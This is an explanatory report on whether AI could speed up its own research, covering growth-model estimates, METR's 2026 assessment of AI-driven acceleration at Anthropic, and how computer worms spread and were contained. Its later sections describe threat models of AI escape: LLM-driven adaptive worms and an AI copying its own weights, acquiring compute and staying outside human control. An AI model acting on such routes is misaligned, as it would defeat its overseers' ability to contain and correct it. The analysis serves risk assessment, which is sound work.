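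The estimate of the elasticity uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. The data include salaries relative to the price of computing, and research compute per employee. If companies greatly increase compute per employee when compute gets cheaper, compute and employees are easy to substitute for each other.

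Their answer depended on what they counted as an input. When they used raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, far above 1. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

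The reversal comes from the growth of the models. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies bought much more of it per employee. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than salaries did. Since companies kept spending a larger share of their money on compute, this version of the analysis suggests that their researchers needed the experiments.

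The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, this assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warned that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89, below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

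Even a good estimate from the past might not hold during an explosion. In an online comment, Whitfill noted that if the elasticity falls over time, progress might take off and then fizzle when the elasticity drops below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's related point that how far software could improve before compute became a bottleneck depends on how strongly experiments and insight rely on each other. Epoch knew of no good estimate of this dependence for AI research, and added that inputs commonly depend on each other in other parts of the economy.

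The shortage of compute would matter much less if AI researchers could learn most of what they need from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers would still have to run large tests occasionally.

### People, data and money

Human labour can also be a bottleneck. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models a project as a series of decisions, some so new that an AI agent can't guess what the person in charge wants. People have to make those decisions and check the results, so a project twice as long takes about twice as much human effort. In his simulations, a much more capable agent cut the human effort per decision by more than half, but total human effort still grew in proportion to the project's length.

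The proportional growth follows directly from Liang's assumptions, as he acknowledges, so the simulations aren't evidence that real projects behave this way. He says the model is most likely to fail if an agent learns while it works and so needs less guidance over time. The model is useful for distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that replaces them. As long as a fixed share of the decisions needs a person, the loop can't run faster than people make those decisions.

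That share may shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of better technology, which lets a unit of compute do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share falls from 5% to 2.5%, the same people can put twice as much effort into each remaining task. An explosion then depends on how fast AI learns the tasks it can't yet do, as well as on how efficient it becomes at the others. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so it may still be too favourable to an explosion.

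Data could also be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues report one researcher's view that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Filtering the text used in pretraining seems to give a one-time gain, while AI systems might create new exercises for later training indefinitely. Other researchers find that most new algorithms let a model learn more from the data it has. If so, data would be less likely to hold back progress.

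Training compute may limit progress even if AI researchers have plenty of new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms work well only in ever larger training runs, progress on a fixed stock of chips would stall. But developers may have found such algorithms because they expected more compute every year and looked for methods to suit it. AI researchers with fixed hardware might look for different methods.

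Compute and data can grow too, because a company that sells better AI earns more money to buy both. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model and show that it could in principle sustain an acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so. The economic loop would be slower than the software loop because it depends on sales, investors and building data centres.

### How close the loop was in 2026

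Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, also tried to measure how strong the software loop had become by September 2026. They use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. They test for a weaker condition, a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs did not grow.

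They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that gaining one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that research effort and efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. An acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point of capability makes research at least 15% more productive.

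The actual figure was about 9% per point, which is a fourfold productivity gain spread evenly over 16 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

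Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people's reports about their own work. If the real gain were only twofold, it would work out to about 4% per point. Faster coding also doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount, since experiments still take time. For both reasons, the loop was probably weaker than the 9% figure implies.

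Other uncertainties could instead put the gain above the threshold. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. One estimate in their paper also has efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if everything else stayed the same. But the threshold would be higher if research effort was growing faster than they assumed, and OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

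The calibration is therefore more useful for organising the evidence than for determining whether an acceleration had begun. It predates METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. That speed-up doesn't by itself show that the company had passed the threshold, which depends on how much each further gain in capability adds, not on how much AI already helps. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the future, because the returns to further research may change.

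### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work, a difference that a single score for capability does not capture. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help improve algorithms "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". The software loop needs only the narrow ones. AI might progress rapidly in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but improve slowly at jobs where good data are scarce and success is hard to measure.

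They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could produce an AI system that finds new materials and solves old problems in mathematics but is still unreliable at running a business. A singularity in the efficiency equation would not guarantee a broad acceleration, because unlimited copies of a system that can't do a task may still be unable to do it.

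Even within AI research, the gains could come in a spurt and then stop. By Amdahl's law, if two processes each use half of the compute for training a model and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute can fall by no more than half. Some parts of the work are also already close to their limits. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

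A narrow acceleration could still turn into a broad one. An AI system working only to raise its successor's test scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Either discovery would help in the jobs where a lack of data had been holding AI back.

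## METR's 2026 measurement of the speed-up at Anthropic

Growth models need an estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research, and for most of 2026 the only figures came from AI companies and their staff. On 5 November, METR published an outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and development (R&D) probably caused most of the change.

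An AI company in the early months of an intelligence explosion would see its pace of improvement rise. But the pace would also rise if the company spent more or adopted a good method that a competitor already had.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR's researchers studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training methods had become, figures for training compute and for spending on AI agents, and internal staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not on particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic held back relevant information in a few cases, according to extracts from the study that Zvi quotes.

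The test scores covered three recent models that nobody outside the company could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training finished between July and October. An AI company's researchers use such models before the public does, so released models give an outdated picture of the company's progress.

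METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR's conclusions did depend on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In his reply, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it and so increase the risks that worry METR.

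Readers therefore have to take much of the study on trust. Publishing everything would still have left some doubt, because METR says much of the unpublished evidence could plausibly be read in several ways and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret it.

### The doubling in the test scores

METR's main number comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025 the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

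METR's overall judgement was less exact, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval accounts for variation in the scores but not for doubts about the index itself. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the measured acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can mark, and might not extend to messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast.

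The result also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to the inclusion of unreleased models. Some of those models may add little independent evidence. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, and took them to be other versions of the same trained systems. The scores in each pair differ by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace.

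The estimated speed-up depends even more on where the break in the trend is placed when few models come after it. Anthropic made similar calculations around the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, close to METR's later result. Moving the break to the next model, Opus 4.6, changed the rise to one from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, more than four times the earlier pace, because the new trend then depended heavily on the jump to Mythos.

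METR had data on more models after the break than Anthropic did in April, and its analysis is evidence against a jump without faster growth afterwards. But dprkay found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. If that is what happened, growth did accelerate, but by less, and part of the year's gain came from introducing a larger family of models, which Anthropic may not be able to repeat every year.

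### Why METR credits AI with most of the change

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the faster pace only if its growth had sped up.

METR guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps" 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Besides ruling out training compute, it relied on interviews, surveys and evidence that readers can't see. The 80% applies only to the increase in pace. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI contributed 80% of the extra 1, or 0.8. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. With the same 80% share, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace implies that AI made Anthropic about 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast.

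Anthropic staff gave far higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

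Nobody knows how to convert such figures into overall progress. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, and the company estimated that it would take about a fortyfold gain to double its progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that progress would much more than double if researchers worked 40 times as fast. By Anthropic's estimate, even a genuine twelvefold gain would be too small to double the pace, so METR's result suggests that the estimate was too pessimistic or that something else also helped.

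In interviews, staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months and found no significant shortage of new algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments. However, its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in the result.

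### Anthropic's risk report and automation index

Anthropic had already described the speed-up in its August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently than before, because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

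METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said the public version of the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

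The August and November figures differ less than they appear to. Anthropic compared its pace with what people could have managed without AI, while METR compared it with the company's own past pace. METR's central estimates imply that Anthropic was working about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI, which is still below two.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In a filing for its planned sale of shares, the company said it might meet this threshold "imminently". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, concluded from the study that Anthropic had already met it. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's position relative to the threshold.

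Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the work AI does rather than how fast the work goes. It grades each piece of work from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but no area had reached AL5.

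If these shares correspond roughly to working time, the work that Claude leads can't by itself explain METR's result. Even if that 26% took no time and everything else stayed at its old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain would then have to come from people and AI working together, as the staff told METR.

The index has its own weaknesses. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess AI's work. Todd extrapolates from the company's figures that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the last tasks AI takes over may be much harder than those it took over in the first six months.

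### Catching up and spending more

The doubling could have come from a method that Anthropic adopted late. After METR published, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the industry's best score had already begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI, which had started to train "reasoning" models to work through problems at length before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025, and the industry's best score did not speed up again to four times its original rate. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's change, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

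Epoch AI provides some support for the first part of this argument. It fitted several kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, to AI test results and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. On three of four measures, two straight trends described the results best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The trend for reasoning models had a one-time jump and was two to three times as steep.

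METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, so its account is compatible with this explanation. The disagreement is over what happened during 2026. A late start on reasoning models can explain why Anthropic caught up, but it becomes a weaker explanation the longer Anthropic stays ahead and keeps improving faster than OpenAI did.

Higher spending may also explain the speed-up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis suggests that Anthropic sped up largely because it was increasing its spending and other inputs faster. They did not determine how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding about training compute only partly addresses this objection, because companies also spend money on staff, data and inference (running models after training).

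Inference is especially hard to classify. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and it had to pay for the chips that ran them. If extra agents caused the acceleration, AI and spending can be credited equally correctly. The difference matters because a company whose progress depends on buying more inference every year will slow down when its budget or the supply of chips stops growing so quickly, unless each new model also does more useful research with the same chips.

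### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his personal views, objects to treating METR's result as the start of an explosion. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he calls it "weak recursion" when a technology helps to produce more and better versions of itself, which is common. For example, smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In "strong recursion", a technology would plan and build its own successor, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

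Ball accepts the study as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that people usually specified those tasks, following goals that managers had set. The automation index supports his view, since Anthropic itself reports no fully autonomous area of research.

Ball works for OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic and also uses AI to build AI, so his employer has an interest in how governments treat the practice. He does not want them to ban it. His distinction can still be useful. Whether people remain in charge affects whether they could stop, but it does not determine how fast progress goes, and Ball thinks weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than anything seen so far. Zvi notes that a naive extrapolation of METR's result would put full recursive self-improvement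 less than a year away. He and Ball disagree mainly about whether AI that helps with most of the research will soon be able to direct it.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that it will. Companies have improved their models largely by rewarding them for answers that a computer can check, and the tests behind METR's index measure the same skill. This method suits writing code but not choosing research questions, because someone or something has to judge which questions are worth asking. He also expects a closed loop of self-improvement to narrow, since many copies of one model tend to converge on the same tasks.

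His best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers that other scientists had submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, and asked those scientists to grade the results. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but they responded poorly to feedback and did not recognise when an approach had failed. Anthropic's Models 3 and 4 finished training around or after that time, so the test may understate what the company's newest systems can do. But the results fit the interviews, in which staff described AI mainly as an assistant.

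Salvaggio also calls METR's report a commission from a company about to sell shares, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic did invite METR, but METR accepts no payment for such work, only access to models and free use of them. A company that wanted to impress investors might want to exaggerate the speed-up, but METR thought Anthropic's public report in August understated it. The redactions are a more serious problem than the timing, because they prevent outsiders from testing METR's reading of the evidence against these other explanations.

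### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September, before METR published, Naam (2026) made a broader argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He agreed that AI was helping to improve itself but saw no sign of acceleration. AI can do more research every year while progress continues at the same rate. He argued that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. On his estimate, the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it would have to be less than twice as strong, so even careful estimates of the loop's strength differ widely.

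METR's study is evidence against Naam's claim about acceleration, at least for one company. By November he had added that Anthropic's faster progress was partly catching up. He also used data on real work. OpenAI reported in September how often its AI succeeded at internal research tasks of different lengths, and published a longer series in November. After allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, Naam calculates from these data that AI at OpenAI completed tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success. At Google the figure was about nine minutes. Estimates from test scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

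Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on the times of generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. A 33-fold gap is also only about five doublings, which would not take long if real tasks lengthened as quickly as test tasks. Naam replies that real tasks at OpenAI have lengthened much more slowly. His figures do not cover Anthropic, so they don't refute METR's estimate, but they show why a doubled pace on tests may not mean a doubled pace in research.

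### One doubling or a pace that keeps doubling

Suppose Anthropic's index used to rise by about 15 points a year and rose by about 30 in the year to October 2026. The pace might stay at 30 points a year or keep doubling every year.

| Year to October | Points gained if the pace doubles once | Points gained if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 | 15 |
| 2026 | 30 | 30 |
| 2027 | 30 | 60 |
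| 2028 | 30 | 120 |

Over two more years, a steady pace of 30 points a year would add 60 points, or four years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubled every year, it would add 180 points, or twelve years' worth. Even then, the pace would never become infinite, because the time between doublings would not shrink.

A single doubling would still be a large change, even though the feedback loop would not keep accelerating progress. If each of Anthropic's points corresponds to about a 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency, as on Epoch's index, 15 points would make algorithms roughly 8 times as efficient and 30 points would make them about 66 times as efficient.

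The two columns are identical up to October 2026, where METR's data end. METR does think AI's contribution grew during that year, and that other causes mattered most near the start. If the total pace stayed level, AI's growing help only replaced other gains that were fading, much as Naam suggests. If those other gains lasted, the pace was still rising in October, and a straight trend line through the year's scores would show only the average pace.

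A reading in April 2027 may not show whether the pace is steady or doubling every year. By then the index would have risen by 15 points at a steady pace and by about 25 if the pace were doubling smoothly. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace already spans about 23 to 42 points over a full year, and half a year would bring fewer models to measure. By October 2027 the rise would be 30 points at a steady pace and 60 with doubling. A rise of 60 points in a year is four times the old pace, which is outside METR's present range, so an equally precise study could probably tell the two apart.

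Such a study would also need to track spending. If the pace doubled again while compute, staff and data kept growing at the same rate as before, better AI would be the likely cause. But if inference spending had also grown much faster, the result would be as ambiguous as it is now. Scores from several companies would help distinguish a general acceleration from one company catching up, and OpenAI's record of real tasks would show whether the gains extend beyond tests.

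OpenAI has proposed using perplexity instead. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Unlike most tests, perplexity has no pass mark, but it covers only pretraining and is weak evidence of how well an agent does research.

Ordinary tests are becoming less useful for this purpose. Two weeks after the Anthropic study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the research-related abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure. If models reach the top of a test, their scores level off even if their abilities keep growing, so an acceleration could look like a slowdown.

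Later studies of Anthropic may at least be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have. They can publish their assessments without prior approval, although Anthropic can remove customer data, privileged information and some details of how its models work.

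## How fast computer worms spread and how they were stopped

The best historical evidence on whether AI could spread across the world's computers comes from computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help. People have released worms onto the internet since 1988, and defenders have had very mixed success in stopping them.

### Why the spread levels off

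Many worms look for new machines by trying internet addresses at random. At first, almost every vulnerable machine they find is still uninfected, so each copy produces new copies at a steady rate and the total grows exponentially. Later, more and more attempts reach machines that already have the worm. If I is the number of infected machines and N is the number of vulnerable ones, then

dI/dt = r × I × (1 − I/N)

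where r is the rate at which one copy infects other machines while targets are plentiful. The part in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm hasn't reached yet. It falls from nearly 1 to 0, which produces the same S-shaped logistic curve that biologists expect from fruit flies in a bottle.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The table is based on one initially infected machine and an assumed 75,000 vulnerable machines.

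| Time after release | Doubling without limit | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 133 | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 17,800 | 14,400 |
| 2.5 minutes | 205,000 | 54,900 |
| 3 minutes | 2.4 million | 72,700 |
| 4 minutes | 316 million | 75,000 |

The two columns are almost identical for the first minute, so nobody could have told from the early growth alone where it would level off. With ten times as many vulnerable machines, the worm's growth would have levelled off only 28 seconds later.

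Defenders can lower N by patching machines in advance. They can also disconnect infected machines, and the outbreak shrinks if each one infects, on average, fewer than one other machine before it goes offline. This is the same threshold as k = 1 in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. At Slammer's early pace, defenders would have had about 12 seconds to disconnect each infected machine. They would have had about 53 minutes with the Code Red worm of 2001, which doubled every 37 minutes.

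### The Morris worm

The first worm to disrupt much of the internet, written by a graduate student named Robert Morris, started from a computer at MIT on the evening of 2 November 1988. The internet then had just over 60,000 computers, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991).

*The Morris Worm*, a thirty-year retrospective, gives the usual estimate that the worm reached 6,000 computers within 24 hours. The basis for this number is weak. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later recalled that somebody guessed that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected a tenth of them. Spafford writes only of "thousands of machines" in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*.

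Teams at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere took the worm apart and sent out fixes within a few days. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes the work at MIT. Some sites had protected themselves by disconnecting from the network, but this made the response harder to coordinate because it cut them off from the emails that explained how to remove the worm.

### Slammer

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday. It infected computers running certain Microsoft database software, although Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. In a fuller study, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the same researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because mistakes in the worm's random-number generator kept some copies from ever contacting the parts of the internet that the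 researchers were watching.

Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The logistic model predicts that this would take under three minutes, but it assumes that every copy can keep working at full speed. After about three minutes, Slammer's copies were together trying 55 million addresses a second, and many networks had no capacity left. New copies had to share connections with older ones, so growth slowed.

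Slammer's traffic alone caused flight cancellations, cash machine outages and the failure of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre, although the worm carried no instructions to damage anything.

Many network operators reacted quickly and began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour. The filters reduced the load on the networks, but Moore and colleagues found that filtering "did nothing to limit the worm's spread", because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Slammer was also unusually easy to filter, because its traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few people needed. If the worm had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm did.

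Cleaning up was easier than preventing the spread. An expert quoted by IT World Canada said that restarting the server and then patching it or closing the channel was enough. But people knew to do this only because Slammer generated so much traffic. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a worm could stop searching once it had infected every vulnerable machine, then lie dormant on more than 75,000 of them. Defenders might have needed hours or days to identify such an attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. The researchers concluded that defences against worms this fast have to work automatically.

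### Conficker

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. One security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, estimates that between five and thirteen million computers were infected a year after the worm's release.

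The main worry was what Conficker's unknown author might do with so many machines. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet names and checked them for new instructions. The author needed to register only one of those names to send instructions, so defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, formed a working group to block the names.

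The author then released a version that generated 50,000 names a day. The group had less than three weeks to arrange the blocking, with help from more than a hundred countries. It mostly succeeded, but small mistakes allowed the author to update nearly a million machines. The new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, without using the names.

Members of the group considered their biggest success to be keeping Conficker's author from controlling most of the infected machines. The worst known use of the worm was to sell fake antivirus software. It is hard to say how much credit the group deserves, because the author does not seem to have tried very hard and may have been frightened off by the publicity.

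The group said its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tracked these computers through their continuing attempts to contact the blocked names. Nearly a million were still infected six years later, though the attackers had long since abandoned them. At the median rate for the 62 countries studied, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. National centres that helped people clean their computers made no visible difference.

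Dark Reading's *Conficker* reports that one security company's software detected and blocked the Conficker worm about 330,000 times in 2017, nine years after its release. These were blocked infections rather than infected machines, but they show that the worm was still circulating.

### Worms that use language models

Researchers have also built worms that use language models. Morris II, an early laboratory example, was text that caused one AI email assistant to pass it on to other assistants. The worm spread through the models but did not use them to plan anything.

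*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to plan. The model examines each new machine, chooses an approach and tries another if that one fails. The worm ran the model, whose weights anyone can download, on infected machines with suitable graphics processors, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to those machines. The researchers built the worm and tested it on an isolated network of 33 machines, and they withheld details that would help others rebuild it.

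In fifteen week-long trials, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, with some copies seven generations from the original. It also used public security notices to exploit three weaknesses disclosed after the model's training ended. A traditional worm has a fixed set of methods, so patching the weaknesses it relies on is enough to stop it, but this one might respond to the same patches by searching for another way in.

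The worm took about five days to reach half the network because the model had to answer hundreds of queries for each target. By comparison, Slammer at its early pace went from one machine to sixteen in 34 seconds. The number of machines infected by the slower worm grew roughly in a straight line at first, rather than exponentially. One possible reason is that many copies had to share the few machines that could run the model.

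The test conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one known type of weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. The researchers also gave the worm special tools for installing its copies, because the model made too many mistakes without them. But they used a fairly small model and chose not to hide the worm.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate in secret. Defenders could still stop its spread by patching machines, isolating infected ones and dividing networks into separate parts.

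Guan and colleagues argue that nobody could stop the worm from one central point. No AI company could cut it off, since it doesn't use any company's service. But it needs machines with the right processors to run its model, and their owners could disconnect them. Copies on weaker machines would then have no model to use unless they could reach one elsewhere.

### How an AI would differ from a worm

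Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet. An AI model's weights can take up many gigabytes, and sending 50 gigabytes over a 100-megabit connection takes more than an hour. An AI that had to copy its weights to each new machine therefore could not spread nearly as fast as Slammer, and the transfers would be much easier to notice. Spreading this way is still possible in principle. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), models copied weights between vulnerable test machines without human help.

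An AI would also have fewer computers to spread to. Conficker could run on an ordinary home computer, but a large AI model needs expensive chips. This makes N smaller in the logistic model, and the owners of such chips have good reason to track their use.

However, the logistic model treats N, the number of possible targets, as fixed, and an AI might be able to raise it. Conficker improved only when its author wrote a new version, which happened four times in less than five months. An AI that found new weaknesses by itself could keep adding machines to N. Defenders could use AI to find and patch the same weaknesses, so N would depend on which side worked faster. People took a long time to install the patches against Slammer and Conficker, which suggests that finding a weakness first is not enough for the defenders.

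Slammer's growth was exponential rather than hyperbolic because the 75,000th copy was no better at spreading than the first. Growth would also be exponential for an AI that copied itself without using the extra machines to improve.

An AI might be harder to contain than Conficker. The machines Conficker infected depended on its author for new instructions, so most of them did little harm once the working group had cut them off. A copy of an AI that ran on its own hardware could decide what to do next without outside instructions. Defenders would then have to find and clean the machines, which they failed to do with Conficker, although they would have far fewer to search.

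## Whether an AI could copy itself and train on scattered machines

An AI that copied itself from machine to machine would need much more than Slammer did: its weights, hardware able to run them, and usually money for the hardware. It would also need distributed training to build a better model on those scattered machines.

### What a self-copying AI needs

Min (2026) reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have all treated self-replication as a warning sign, because an AI system that can spread may become harder to control.

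*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four tasks. An AI would have to obtain its own weights, set up working copies on new machines, get the money or computing power to run them, and keep its access to those machines while staying outside human control.

Companies guard the weights of their best models, so an AI such as Claude or GPT would have to get its weights off its developer's servers to copy itself elsewhere. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. Open models are usually less capable, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside estimates that they are only four to eight months behind. If a closed model becomes able to spread by itself, an open model may be able to do the same within a year, even if nobody steals the closed model's weights.

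### Tests of the parts and of the whole process

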